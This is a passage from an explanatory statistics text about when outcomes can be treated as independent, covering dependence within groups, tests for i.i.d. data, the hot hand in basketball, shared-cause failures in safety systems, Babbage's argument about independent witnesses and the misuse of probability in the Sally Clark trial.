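These figures are for long series. Samples of 100 cases tend to understate the correlation, which is why the simulation gave 0.12 for the four-case version rather than 0.14. The last column is a rough estimate of how many cases a researcher would need for a four in five chance of detecting the correlation between adjacent cases. Berk and Freedman add that laws, procedures and the mix of offenders also change over time, so even a very large sample may not be enough.

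Dependence can also arise within groups, such as pupils at the same school or patients at the same clinic. Suppose that each group has m members and that any two members of a group have a correlation of r. Each person is then correlated with m − 1 others, so the variance of the average grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)r.

If half of all people answer yes to a question and answers within a group have a correlation of 0.02, learning that one member said yes raises the probability for another member only from 50% to 51%. But with 50 people per group, the factor is 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98, so 1,000 people in 20 groups provide about as much information as 505 independent people. Recruiting ten times as many people from the same 20 groups would raise that number only to about 911, and no number of recruits could raise it above 1,000. In the coin-flipping experiment, a correlation of only about 0.001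 between flips by the same person made 350,757 flips equivalent to about 41,000 independent ones.

Researchers don't always know where the groups are. Berk and Freedman discuss crime rates in neighbouring districts of a city. A motorway or a park may separate two districts that are close together on the map, while a main road may connect two that are far apart. Social ties may matter more than these barriers and roads.

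### What different tests detect

Mayo and Spanos (2004) complain in *Methodology in Practice* that software has made statistical methods much easier to apply, but that researchers haven't paid matching attention to checking the assumptions. Several tests can detect dependence, but each is sensitive to particular kinds.

A runs test counts stretches of identical outcomes. If 17 citations are scattered at random among 100 cases, there will be about 29 runs, with a standard deviation of 2.8. An officer influenced only by the previous case would produce about 18 runs, which is four standard deviations too few, so the test would detect the dependence. An officer influenced by the previous four cases would produce about 25, which could easily occur by chance. The test would also miss the dependence if two officers took alternate cases and each was influenced only by their own last decision. Adjacent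 cases would then be independent, so the expected number of runs would be the same as for a fully independent series.

An autocorrelation test measures the correlation between outcomes one place apart, two places apart, and so on. In an independent series of n outcomes, each measured correlation has a standard error of about 1/√n. The test could reveal the effect of the two officers, because cases two places apart would be correlated. *IID Time Series Testing* (2022) extends the method to functions of the data. For example, correlations between the squares of daily price changes can show that large changes tend to follow large ones, even if nobody can predict their direction.

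But an autocorrelation test compares outcomes only in pairs. If somebody repeatedly flips two fair coins and then places a third by Sonin's rule, the correlation is still zero at every distance, even though the first two coins determine the third.

A third approach is to compare how probable the data are under independence and under a specific alternative. A typical record of 100 cases from the officer influenced only by the previous case is about 600 times as probable under that model as under independence with the same citation rate. For the officer who thinks back over four cases, the ratio is only about 13, and the researcher has to have thought of the four-case model to get it. With a one-case model, the best ratio they could typically get is about 2.5.

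*Testing exchangeability* (2021) presents a test designed to detect Markov chains with a memory of one step. Given enough tosses, the test is also certain to detect a coin whose bias keeps switching back and forth at fixed intervals. But no test is certain to detect a single switch, because the tosses before the switch may happen to look like those after it.

*A General Test for Independent and Identically Distributed Hypothesis* (Li, Mueller and Yao, 2025) presents a test that is meant to work without specifying an alternative. It compares observations that are close together in the sequence with observations in general. If the data are i.i.d., the close ones should be no more alike than the rest. In simulations with 400 or 800 observations, a test for shifts in the average missed a sudden change in variance and two kinds of serial dependence, while autocorrelation-type tests missed the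 change in variance. The new test had some power against all of these, although specialised tests sometimes did better on the problems they were designed for. Because it compares observations two at a time, it should largely miss a pattern that appears only in groups of three, like Sonin's.

### Why no test can establish independence in general

For any test of independence on 100 coin tosses, a device could pass every time even though its tosses are heavily dependent. The device would produce one of two sequences, each with probability 1/2, that both pass the test but differ in several places. The first place where they differ would reveal all the later results. *Diagnostics Cannot Have Much Power Against General Alternatives* (2009) concludes more generally that data cannot be used to test independence against every form of dependence.

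A fixed hidden state is also undetectable in a single series. Whichever coin Ben had, its tosses were i.i.d., so the results could not show that he might have had a different one. For this reason, *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction* (2025) treats the i.i.d. and exchangeability assumptions as equivalent for infinite sequences. Ben could detect the dependence only by comparing several series, each made with a coin chosen in the same way.

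Given unlimited data from a stationary and ergodic process, some tests of whether a single series is i.i.d. are certain to settle on the right answer eventually. Mathematicians usually study the question under these two conditions. Stationary means that the probabilities stay the same over time, and ergodic means that the frequencies in one endless record match those probabilities. Morvai and Weiss discovered one such test, and *Inferring the mixing properties of an ergodic process* (2021) derives another. Neither guarantees a correct answer after any particular number of observations.

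Testing whether two series are independent of each other is harder. Yao (2026), in *Independence Is Not Always Consistently Testable*, proves that no test can do this for all stationary and ergodic processes, even if every outcome is a yes or a no. If a test eventually detects every kind of dependence, then for some pair of independent series its probability of a false alarm keeps returning to about 1/2 or more, however long the record gets.

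A simplified version of one step in the proof uses two lamps that are on and off in alternate seconds. One stays dark for an extra second every 10,007 seconds and the other every 10,009, and they start at independent, random points in their cycles. In about 98% of records lasting 100 seconds, neither lamp has its extra second of darkness. In half of those, the lamps go on and off together throughout, as if they shared a switch. A longer record would show that they don't, but lamps with longer cycles could mislead in the same way over that record too. Yao combines infinitely many such cycles in one pair of series, so a record of any length can be misleading.

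Yao and Zhou (2026), in *A Spectral Boundary for Independence Learnability*, propose a test that keeps one record still, slides the other along it, and measures the dependence at each position. If the series are independent, the true alignment should be no different from the others, so an unusually high score there is evidence of dependence. With enough data, this works for any two stationary and ergodic series that don't share a persistent rhythm, an oscillation that never dies away. If they might share one, no test can work in every case, even if the researcher knows its frequency in advance. Two independent rhythms with almost the same frequency can stay aligned for longer than any given record.

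Stronger assumptions make testing for independence easier. According to *Asymptotic nonparametric statistical analysis of stationary time series* (2019), testing becomes possible if the two series, whenever they are independent, form a Markov chain with a known length of memory. But Yao and Zhou point out that a conclusion of independence based on such an assumption may be wrong if the real process falls outside the assumed class. A test can therefore add to what somebody knows about how the outcomes arose, for example that a person tossed a coin against a wall, but it can't replace that knowledge.

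A researcher who only needs the right standard error can sometimes estimate it by repeating the study, without knowing how cases within a sample depend on each other. The abstract of a later edition, *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments* (2009), recommends repeating studies. Twenty separate samples of 100 cases would show how much the citation rate varies from sample to sample, and would give the standard error to within about 16%. The researcher would still have to assume that the samples are independent of each other.

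### When the error is small enough to ignore

Treating outcomes as independent can be a good enough approximation for some purposes even when they are not exactly independent. An essay on the website Edge argues that scientists should retire "the fiction of statistical independence". It says that everything is causally connected, if only by gravity, and that scientists assume independence mainly because it makes the mathematics easy. Convenience is no evidence that outcomes are independent, but the fact that everything is connected shows at most that independence is rarely exact.

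*Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction* concedes that the i.i.d. assumption is very limited, but asks whether it is still a good starting point. In its favour, the paper cites the power of the methods built on it and the many ways researchers have relaxed it. Greenland gives an example of a false theory that was useful. People once blamed malaria on bad air from swamps, so they drained the swamps and built raised houses, and both measures worked. But the theory would not have helped anyone decide whether to buy a mosquito net. Similarly, an independence assumption can be good enough for one calculation and badly wrong for another.

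Dependence affects the standard error of an average through the sum of each outcome's correlations with all the others. If that sum is s, the correct variance is (1 + s) times the variance calculated by assuming independence. When s is small, the usual standard error is off by a proportion of about s/2, so keeping the error within 5% requires s to be below about 0.1. That means a correlation of less than 0.05 between adjacent cases in a Markov chain like the first probation example, or less than 0.002 between members in groups of 50.

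The drawing of names for opinion polls easily meets this standard. Pollsters don't pick the same person twice, so the draws are slightly dependent, with a correlation of −1/(N − 1) in a population of N. For 1,000 people drawn at random from 10 million, s is about −0.0001, and the usual standard error is too large by 0.005%. For 50 people drawn from 100, s is about −0.5, and the usual standard error is too large by about 40%.

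Sometimes the effects of large dependences cancel out. Berk and Freedman consider an experiment in which researchers randomly assign 500 of 1,000 subjects to a treatment and use the other 500 for comparison. The two groups are dependent because anyone in one group can't be in the other, and the subjects within each group are dependent because nobody can be picked twice. If the treatment has no effect, the dependence within the groups roughly halves the variance of each group's average. But when one group's average is too high, the other's must be too low by the same amount, which doubles the variance of the difference between them. The correct variance of the difference is 4σ²/999, almost the same as the 4σ²/1,000 given by the formula for independent groups.

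As with the wobbling coins, long runs are much more sensitive to dependence than averages are. Suppose adjacent tosses of a coin that lands heads half the time have a correlation of 0.05. The usual standard error for the share of heads is too small by only about 5%, but ten heads in a row are 55% more likely than with independent tosses.

A researcher can also calculate how much dependence would change a conclusion. In another hypothetical example from Berk and Freedman, black people make up 34% of those on probation in a district but 45% of those who receive citations (54 of 119). The difference is 2.41 standard errors. If the citations were independent and race made no difference, a difference this large would occur only about once in 100 times. But officers might work through one neighbourhood at a time, so that people cited consecutively tend to be of the same race. If race followed a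 Markov chain with a correlation of 0.36 or more between consecutive citations, the difference would no longer be significant at the usual 5% level. A difference of five standard errors would still be significant unless the correlation was above 0.8.

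## Skill, luck and streaks

If one basketball player hits 56% of her shots and another hits 50%, the first may be more skilful or may just have been luckier. A separate question is whether a player's own ability changes, so that she is more likely to score during a hot spell than at other times. The two questions are easy to confuse because good players and streaky players both have long runs of hits. You can compare players' totals to find out whether they differ in skill, but you need the order of a player's hits and misses to find out whether her ability changes.

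### Separating skill from luck

Think of skill as the hit rate that a player would settle at over a very long series of shots. Then

observed hit rate = skill + luck.

Luck averages zero at every level of skill, so the two are uncorrelated across players and their variances add:

observed variance = skill variance + luck variance.

Suppose every player in a league takes 500 shots, the average hit rate is 50%, and the players' hit rates have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If a player's shots are independent given her skill, luck has a standard deviation of

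√(0.5 × 0.5/500) = 0.0224,

or 2.2 percentage points. The square of this is 5, and the square of the observed 3 points is 9. That leaves 4 for skill, which therefore has a standard deviation of 2 points.

Skill accounts for 4/9 of the variance, so on average 4/9 of a player's distance from the mean will last. A player who hit 56% was 6 points above the mean, so we should expect her to hit about

50 + 6 × 4/9 = 52.7%

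of her next 500 shots. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Her skill needn't have changed. She probably hit 56% partly through luck, and luck doesn't carry over. If skill and luck both follow bell curves, she has only an 11% chance of hitting 56% or more again.

By the same reasoning, we should expect a player who hit 44% to hit 47.3% next time. A coach who gave extra training to the worst shooters would therefore see them improve even if the training was useless. The effect also works backwards, so players who hit 56% of their second 500 shots will have hit about 52.7% of their first 500, on average.

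With more shots, luck matters less:

| Shots per player | Standard deviation due to luck (percentage points) | Share of variance due to skill | Expected future hit rate of a player who hit 56% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 | 7% | 50.4% |
| 500 | 2.2 | 44% | 52.7% |
| 2,500 | 1.0 | 80% | 54.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 94% | 55.6% |

If the league had only 30 players, the data would be compatible with a standard deviation for skill anywhere from about 0.8 to 3.4 points. In a league of 100 equally good players, the best record after 500 shots would still average about 55.6%.

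The calculation also assumes that each player's ability stays the same. If hot and cold spells gave adjacent shots a correlation of 0.2, and the correlation died away as in a Markov chain for shots further apart, the variance due to luck would be 1.5 times as large and the standard deviation for skill would be 1.2 points rather than 2. So you can't fully work out how players differ in skill without knowing something about streaks.

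In figures from Ritzwoller and Romano's *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy* (2019), the middle half of NBA basketball players who took more than 300 shots in the 2018–19 season had hit rates within 7.6 percentage points of each other. If hit rates follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 5.6 points. Even if everyone had taken only 300 shots, chance alone would give a standard deviation of just 2.9 points. Subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of 4.8 points for lasting differences between players. But some of those differences come from the kinds of shots players take. Someone who shoots mostly from right under the basket will have a high hit rate without being a better shooter.

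Regression to the mean can look like a loss of form. *From streaks to synergies* (Bozhidarova, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares two NBA teams in the 2024–25 season. The Cleveland Cavaliers won 85% of their games in the first half of the season and 73% in the second, while the Indiana Pacers improved from 53% to 68% and then knocked Cleveland out of the playoffs. Bozhidarova and colleagues think such examples support the idea that late-season momentum matters a great deal.

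The evidence is weaker than it looks. Each half of the season has only 41 games, so even if a team's strength never changes, its win rates in the two halves will typically differ by about 9 to 11 percentage points. Changes of 12 and 15 points are not much larger. With 30 teams in the league, luck alone should give five or six of them a change as unusual as Cleveland's. The researchers also picked these two teams because their records moved in opposite directions.

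### How long it takes for skill to show

Poker players and fund managers can also be skilful or lucky, and skill takes longer to show when luck has a larger effect on each result. Suppose that luck makes a poker player's winnings over 100 hands vary with a standard deviation of 100 big blinds (the big blind is a compulsory bet that sets the scale of the stakes), and that long-run average winnings per 100 hands have a standard deviation of 10 big blinds across players. Suppose also that luck makes a fund's yearly return relative to the market vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and that long-run average returns have a standard deviation of 1 point across managers.

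If skill and luck follow bell curves, somebody who finishes in the top half of the ranking in one period will do so again in the next with probability

1/2 + (1/π) arcsin(s),

where s is the share of the variance due to skill. The assumed figures give:

| Length of each period | Share of variance due to skill | Probability of staying in the top half |
|---|---|---|
| 300 poker hands | 3% | 51% |
| 10,000 poker hands | 50% | 67% |
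| 90,000 poker hands | 90% | 86% |
| 1 year of fund returns | 4% | 51% |
| 10 years of fund returns | 29% | 59% |
| 25 years of fund returns | 50% | 67% |

A good evening at the poker table and a good year for a fund are almost equally weak evidence of skill. But a keen online player can soon play 10,000 hands, while a fund manager needs 25 years to build an equally informative record. Even a long run of good years may be weak evidence of skill if there are many funds. If 1,000 managers each had an even chance of beating the market every year, about one would do it ten years in a row.

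Ritzwoller and Romano note that the tests they developed for basketball also apply to the persistence of mutual funds' performance. But persistent results don't have to come from skill. A fund with high fees will tend to trail the market year after year even if its managers choose shares at random. A fund that specialises in one industry will do well for as long as that industry does. Other funds that specialise in it will do well for the same reason, so ten successful funds may be much weaker evidence of skill than ten successful poker players.

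### The hot hand

In 1985 the psychologists Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky published *The Hot Hand in Basketball*, a study of whether players have spells of unusually good shooting. Most fans believed they do. The psychologists asked 100 fans to imagine a player who makes half of his shots. On average, the fans thought he would make 61% of his shots after a hit and 42% after a miss.

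Shots in real games vary in difficulty, so the psychologists also ran an experiment with 26 players from Cornell University's teams. Each player shot from a distance at which they were expected to hit about half the time. Nearly all the players took 100 shots, changing position after each one. On average they hit 49% after three or more hits in a row and 45% after three or more misses. Chance could easily have produced a difference that small. The psychologists concluded that belief in the hot hand was "a powerful and widely shared cognitive illusion", and most researchers accepted this for the next three decades.

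Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, showed that the comparison was biased. In a series of 100 shots, a player whose chance of hitting never changes should on average have a hit rate about 8 percentage points lower after three hits than after three misses.

### Eight sequences of three tosses

Three tosses of a fair coin are enough to show the bias. Suppose you toss the coin three times, look only at the tosses that come straight after a head, and work out what proportion of them are heads. There are eight equally likely sequences:

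| Sequence | Tosses that follow a head | Heads among them | Proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | – | – |
| TTH | 0 | – | – |
| THT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTH | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| THH | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| HHT | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| HHH | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The first two sequences have no toss after a head, so they give no proportion. The average of the other six is

(0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1/2 + 1)/6 = 5/12,

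or about 42%.

The coin is still fair and its tosses independent. In the whole table, eight tosses follow a head, and half of them are heads. The average of the proportions is lower because it gives every sequence the same weight. HHH has two heads that follow a head, but it counts no more than THH, which has one.

*The Hot Hand in the Wild* (Pelechrinis and Winston, 2020) explains the bias another way. Suppose a player has hit exactly 10 of 20 shots, and you pick one of the hits at random. Just as drawing an ace leaves fewer aces in the deck, picking a hit leaves only nine hits among the other 19 shots, so the next shot is a hit with probability 9/19, or 47%.

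For tosses that follow a single head, there is an exact formula. Janisch (2024), in *Alternative proof for the bias of the hot hand statistic*, derives it for n independent trials with a probability p of success. The expected proportion is

p/(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹) − (1 − p)/(n − 1).

For three tosses of a fair coin this gives 2/3 − 1/4 = 5/12, as in the table. For 100 tosses it gives 49.5%, so the bias almost disappears.

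Longer streaks make the bias much larger. If another head follows three heads in a row, the next toss counts too, because the last three tosses are again all heads. After a tail, no toss counts until there have been three more heads in a row. Tails that end a streak therefore tend to come in sequences with few tosses that count, where each one has a large effect on the proportion. In 100 tosses, the expected proportion of heads after five heads in a row is 35%.

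Miller and Sanjurjo show how to make money from this by selling a 5-dollar lottery ticket that depends on four tosses of a fair coin. The ticket pays 10 dollars if more than half of the tosses that follow a head are heads, and nothing if fewer than half are. If exactly half are heads, or if no toss follows a head, the seller tosses the coin four more times. Of the 16 possible sequences, four win, six lose and six lead to another try, so the ticket is worth only 4 dollars, even though the bet sounds fair.

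### What the corrected figures show

A player with constant ability should do about 8 percentage points worse after three hits than after three misses, but the Cornell players did about 4 points better. Miller and Sanjurjo calculated the bias separately for each player, using the player's own hit rate and number of shots. Correcting for it raised the average difference from 3 or 4 points, depending on rounding, to 13, with a standard error of 4.7. For comparison, the best three-point shooter in the NBA in 2015–16 was 12 points better than the median one. One player had to be left out because she took no shots after three hits in a row. Of the other 25, 19 shot better after hits than after misses, and the difference was statistically significant for five of them, compared with about one expected by chance.

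They also ran a test that avoids the bias. If a player's ability is constant, her shots are exchangeable, meaning every order of the same hits and misses is equally likely. You can shuffle her record many times, calculate the difference for each shuffled version, and see how unusual the real difference is. The bias affects the shuffled records as much as the real one, so it doesn't distort the comparison. This test gave much the same result.

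Correcting for the bias changed the results of other studies too. In a later experiment modelled on the one at Cornell, players took only 40 shots each, and their hit rate was 2 percentage points lower after three hits than after three misses. With so few shots, a player with a constant chance of hitting would be expected to show a rate about 20 points lower, so the corrected difference is about +18. The corrected difference is +8 for 33 players in the NBA's three-point contest, and +7 and +4 in two experiments with only a few shooters but at least 540 shots from each.

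These differences may understate how much better players are when they are hot, because a run of hits doesn't prove that a player is in a hot spell. Suppose a player hits 60% of her shots when hot and 45% otherwise, and is hot a fifth of the time. After three hits in a row, the chance that she is hot is only 37%. If her state doesn't change between these shots, she will hit 50.6% after three hits and 46.3% after three misses. The difference is only about 4 points, although being hot adds 15 points to her hit rate. Some researchers therefore fit a model in which the hot and cold states are hidden. *A Bayesian hidden Markov model for assessing the hot hand phenomenon* (Calvo, Armero and Spezia, 2023) does this for 11,042 shots by the Miami Heat.

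### One very streaky shooter

Ritzwoller and Romano accept the correction but doubt that the Cornell data can show much about basketball players in general. When you test 26 players, some may look streaky by luck. After they allowed for this, only one player, listed as Shooter 109, consistently stood out. He missed his first nine shots. Later he hit 16 out of 17, missed 15 out of 18, and then hit 16 in a row. Only about one in 10,000 random reorderings of his shots showed as strong a link between one shot and the next.

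So the shots of at least one player, Shooter 109, were almost certainly not i.i.d. But much of the evidence about the group comes from him. Ritzwoller and Romano ran eight tests on all the players together, using streaks of one to four shots and two measures of the effect. Four of the tests were significant at the 5% level with Shooter 109 included, but only one was without him. That test compares shots after three hits with shots after three misses, the main comparison in Miller and Sanjurjo's paper, so their result still holds but looks less secure.

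The lack of evidence for streaks among the other players doesn't show that their shooting was steady. Suppose that half of all players have a hit rate that rises 3.8 percentage points after three hits and falls 3.8 points after three misses, while the rest never change. Ritzwoller and Romano consider this a generous assumption, since 3.8 points is half the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of NBA hit rates. By their formula, researchers would need about 17,000 shots for an 80% chance of detecting such an effect. The Cornell players took 2,515 shots, which gives a chance of about 24%. The largest of the four experiments that Ritzwoller and Romano examined, with ten Spanish players, had 8,400 shots.

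Small experiments also tend to exaggerate the effects they find. In this example the average difference between shots after hits and shots after misses is 3.8 points, with a standard error of 4.7. A difference has to be more than 9 points to be significant at the usual level, so any significant result would be more than twice the true effect. The estimates of 4 to 8 points from the larger data sets are more credible than the 13 points from Cornell.

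Miller and Sanjurjo (2024) acknowledge in *A Cold Shower for the Hot Hand Fallacy* that the Cornell data set was too small to test individual players. They analysed four controlled experiments, including several sessions per player over six months. In an earlier version, they reported strong evidence of hot hands in every data set. But Ritzwoller and Romano note that one player stood out in each of the other three experiments as well. It seems fairly safe to conclude that some players are streaky, but not that most are, or by how much.

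### How pooling players creates false streaks

Researchers can find streaks that don't exist if they combine the records of players with different abilities. Suppose one player always has a 60% chance of hitting and another always has a 40% chance, and they take equally many shots. In their combined records, the hit rate is 55% after three hits and 45% after three misses. Neither player is streaky, but the better player produces 77% of the runs of three hits, so a shot that follows such a run is probably hers.

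This could have been a serious problem with the Cornell data, because the players' hit rates ranged from 25% to 61%. The standard deviation of those rates was about 10 points. Luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 5, and lasting differences between the players alone would have produced nearly 9. Even if each player's chance of hitting had stayed constant, combining their records would have produced a false difference of about 8 points. The main analyses avoid this by comparing each player only with himself or herself.

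A recent claim about NBA teams has the same problem. Bozhidarova and colleagues analysed 7,054 regular-season games from 2019–20 to 2024–25 and found that teams won 54.5% of the games that came straight after a win. They took this as a sign of genuine dependence between a team's results, because a process without memory would give 50%. But the 50% figure holds only if all teams are equally good. If teams' underlying win rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, or about 12 wins in an 82-game season, teams with constant strength will also win 54.5% of games after a win.

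A second analysis in the same paper deals with this by shuffling each team's results within a season, which preserves the team's win rate. Winning and losing streaks of up to four games were about as common in the real records as in the shuffled ones, so most of the 54.5% probably comes from differences between teams. Winning streaks of six games were about 15% more common in the real records, but long losing streaks were not clearly more common. Momentum could explain the extra winning streaks, but so could runs of weak opponents or spells without injuries, which shuffling would also break up.

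### How harder shots can hide real streaks

In games, people can also miss a real hot hand. Suppose a player who has just scored is 5 percentage points more likely than usual to hit a shot of a given difficulty. If she then tries a harder shot that lowers her chance by 5 percentage points, her hit rate will be the same as usual, and anyone who looks only at hits and misses will conclude that she has no hot hand.

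Players and their opponents react to hits. Lantis and Nesson's earlier study of NBA games, summarised in their paper *The Hot Hand in the NBA 3-Point Contest* (2021), found that a player who has just scored is more likely to take the team's next shot, and tends to take it sooner and from further away. It also found that the other team is more likely to call a time-out, make a substitution or change the player's defender, and that it guards the player more closely. Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky had found that professionals shot slightly worse after several hits. According to Miller and Sanjurjo, this drop disappears in later studies that even partly control for defence and shot location.

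Pelechrinis and Winston tried to adjust for difficulty using tracking data on about 400,000 shots from two NBA seasons. They trained a neural network to estimate the probability that each shot would go in, based on factors such as the distance to the basket, the type of shot, and the nearest defender's identity and distance. They then simulated every player's shots as independent events with these probabilities and compared the results with the real outcomes after one, two, three or four hits in a row.

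For each length of streak, at least 24 of 153 players met the test's criterion for a hot hand, when chance should produce about eight. But on average across all players, shooting after a run of hits was slightly worse than the difficulty of the shots would suggest. This could be a real decline, or the model may omit something that made those shots harder, such as a second defender closing in.

The count of 24 may be too high. Players averaged about 33 shots after four hits in a row, and a hit rate based on 33 shots has a standard error of nearly 9 points. A player would normally need an effect of about 14 points to pass a test at the 5% level. The average effect among the players who passed was only 5.8 points, which suggests that the test didn't allow for all the luck in the real shots.

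### Shooting from the same place

The NBA's annual three-point contest has no defenders, and players can't choose easier or harder shots as they go. Each player takes five shots from each of five places around the three-point line. According to NBER's *Exploring the 'Hot Hand' in Basketball*, a summary of Lantis and Nesson's study, players hit 53% of the 9,160 shots sampled between 1986 and 2019. Overall, they were about 5 percentage points more likely to make a shot after a hit than after a miss.

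Lantis and Nesson found that this effect depended on staying in the same place. When a player stayed, a hit raised the probability of another by 4.9 to 9.5 percentage points, depending on which of the five shots it was. When a player moved to a new place, a hit on the previous shot lowered the probability by 2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Even three hits in a row made no difference to the first shot from the next place. A miss also seemed to end a streak, since players who had hit two shots and then missed one did no better on the next shot than players who had missed all three.

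Pooling players of different ability is unlikely to explain this. Good shooters are still good after moving two metres along the line, so an effect caused by differences in skill should have survived the move. The researchers suggest that repeating exactly the same movement helps players repeat a success. They conclude that any hot hand probably doesn't carry over to normal play, where consecutive shots usually come from different places.

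That conclusion is plausible but goes slightly beyond what the data support. Only about 1,500 of the shots came straight after a move, so the estimate of −2 percentage points has a standard error of about 2.6. An effect of 3 points could easily have gone unnoticed. Free throws, which players always take from the same line, fit the explanation better. According to Lantis and Nesson, one study of a full NBA season found that hitting a free throw raised the probability of hitting the next by about 3 percentage points, and their own study of 12 seasons found an increase of about 2.

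Fans seem to expect a much larger difference. In the 1985 survey, they thought that a player who hits 70% of his free throws would hit 74% after a hit and 66% after a miss, a difference of 8 points rather than 2 or 3. For ordinary shots, they expected a 19-point difference after a single shot, well above anything in the three-point contest. But Ritzwoller and Romano warn that people often answer hypothetical questions inaccurately, and that the wording of the survey may have suggested that one shot affects the next. They propose an experiment in which observers give the probability of a hit before every shot and are paid according to their accuracy.

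## Multiplying probabilities when witnesses or failures share a cause

Dependence affects the probability of a long run of heads or hits much more than it affects an average. Ignoring it causes the largest errors in estimates of how likely rare events are to happen together.

### Two valves and one shared cause

Suppose a boiler has two safety valves, either of which can prevent an explosion, and each fails to open once in 1,000 uses. If the failures are independent, both valves fail together once in a million uses.

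Now suppose a tenth of each valve's failures come from a shared cause, such as dirty water, that jams both at once. In a million uses, the dirt jams both valves 100 times. Each valve also fails 900 times for reasons of its own, and those failures coincide less than once. The probability that both fail is

0.0001 + 0.0009² = 0.00010081,

or about one in 10,000. Engineers call this the beta-factor model, where beta is the fraction of failures that come from the shared cause.

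| | Independent failures | A tenth from a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Total valve failures per million uses | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Probability that at least one valve fails | 1 in 500 | 1 in 527 |
| Probability that both valves fail | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 9,920 |

An inspector who only counted failures would see nothing wrong. If two events each have probability p and a correlation of r, the probability that both happen is p² + rp(1 − p). Dividing by p², the figure for independent events, gives

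1 + r(1 − p)/p.

Because p is in the denominator, even a weak correlation has a large effect when p is small. The valves' failures have a correlation of 0.1, which would increase the standard error of an average of two outcomes by only 5% but makes a joint failure 101 times as likely as it would be if they were independent.

Halving the failures that each valve has on its own would lower the probability of a joint failure by less than 1%. Under independence, a third valve would reduce the risk to one in a billion, but if the dirt jams that valve too, the risk stays at one in 10,000. To trust the original estimate of one in a million to within a factor of two, the owner would have to know that no more than about one failure in 1,000 has a shared cause.

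### Babbage's six witnesses

People multiplied the error rates of witnesses long before they multiplied the failure rates of valves. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), the philosopher David Hume argued that testimony can establish a miracle only if its being false would be more miraculous than the event. He added that no miracle in history had enough witnesses of unquestioned good sense and integrity.

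The mathematician Charles Babbage replied in the 1830s that enough witnesses could always meet Hume's standard. *On Hume's Argument against Miracles* imagines witnesses who are right 99 times in 100 and are "absolutely unknown to and unconnected with each other". Two of them will both be wrong once in 10,000 cases, and six will all be wrong once in a trillion. Babbage treated past deaths like a long series of black balls drawn from an urn that might also contain a white one, and put the odds against a dead man's return to life at 200 billion to one. All six witnesses being wrong would therefore be five times as improbable as the miracle.

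Babbage's figures can also be used to calculate the probability of the miracle, which comparing two improbabilities doesn't give. Suppose each witness has a 99% chance of reporting the miracle if it happened and a 1% chance if it didn't happen. Each report then multiplies the odds in favour of the miracle by 99. Six reports bring its probability to 82%, and seven to 99.8%.

Suppose, however, that there is also a one in a million chance of an illusion good enough to fool everybody present. If there was no miracle, the probability that all six witnesses report one is now about one in a million, rather than one in a trillion. The miracle's probability stays below 1 in 200,000 however many witnesses are added.

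The philosopher Arif Ahmed identified this weakness in *Hume and the Independent Witnesses* (2015). *Hume, Miracles and the Many Witnesses Objection* (2018) explains the argument with his example of witnesses in sealed cells around a stage, who cannot communicate but all report that a man walked on water. Under Reichenbach's Principle, a correlation arises either because one thing causes the other or because both have a common cause. The sealed cells rule out only the first explanation, because the witnesses all saw the same performance and a good illusion would mislead every one of them.

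Babbage's calculation needs the reports to be conditionally independent, meaning that if there was no miracle, one false report must not make the next more likely. With the figures above, after one false report the next witness still has about a 1% chance of making the same mistake, so someone who checked the witnesses only in pairs would find them almost independent. But the chance is 2% after two false reports, 50% after three, and 99% after four, when an illusion is by far the most likely explanation for the errors.

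The conclusion of Ahmed's argument depends on which explanation a person initially thinks more likely. A miracle and a perfect illusion would produce the same reports, so the reports barely change the ratio of their probabilities. After hearing 500 witnesses, someone who initially favoured the illusion should still favour it, and someone who initially favoured the miracle can continue to do so. Other kinds of evidence could change the ratio, such as a report from someone who watched from underneath the water tank and saw no support.

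Babbage did say that the witnesses must be unconnected, but he was mainly concerned with ruling out collusion. In 1988 the statistician William Kruskal used the exchange between Hume and Babbage to criticise people for assuming independence casually, without considering how common dependence is or how hard independence is to achieve. His modern examples included repeated measurements and the safety of nuclear reactors. An instrument that reads 2% too high will still do so on the hundredth measurement, just as the hundredth witness will see the same illusion as the others.

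### The Sally Clark trial

In November 1999 an English jury convicted Sally Clark of murdering her baby sons, Christopher and Harry, who had died just over a year apart, at 11 and 8 weeks old. The appeal judgment, *Clark, R v* (Kay, 2003), sets out the paediatrician Roy Meadow's evidence on sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), an infant death that remains unexplained after investigation. A large study had estimated the risk of SIDS at 1 in 8,543 for a family like the Clarks, with no smoker, at least one wage earner and no young mother of several children. Meadow multiplied this figure by itself and told the jury that the chance of two such deaths was about 1 in 73 million. He compared it to winning a bet on an 80 to 1 horse in the Grand National four years running.

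The comparison was with a different horse each year, whereas the two babies had the same parents and home. In *Sally Clark Appeal*, a statement for the defence, Dawid points out that brothers may share unmeasured genetic or environmental factors. A first death makes it more likely that such factors are present, and so raises the risk for the second child. The study's report said its figures left out any such factors beyond the ones it listed. The jury saw the table of figures but not this warning.

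The dependence is real, though its size is uncertain. *Risk of Sudden Infant Death Syndrome Among Siblings of Children Who Died* (Glinge, Rossetti and colleagues, 2023) reports that, of 2,384 siblings of SIDS victims in Danish records, eight also died of SIDS. After adjustment for factors including the mother's age and education, the siblings' risk was 3.5 times that of the general population, with a 95% interval from 1.75 to 7. Earlier estimates ranged from 1.7 to 10.1 times, according to *SIDS Recurrence Overestimated, Researchers Say* (Patient Care Online), although the reviewers it quotes think most of these figures are too high.

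Multiplying the second child's risk by 3.5 raises the probability from 1 in 73 million to about 1 in 21 million. The rate of 1 in 8,543 was also imprecise. Dawid roughly calculated its sampling error and found no reason to exclude a rate three times as high. Since Meadow squared the rate, a threefold error becomes a ninefold error in the result. Dawid concluded that it would be hard to rule out a probability of 1 in a million.

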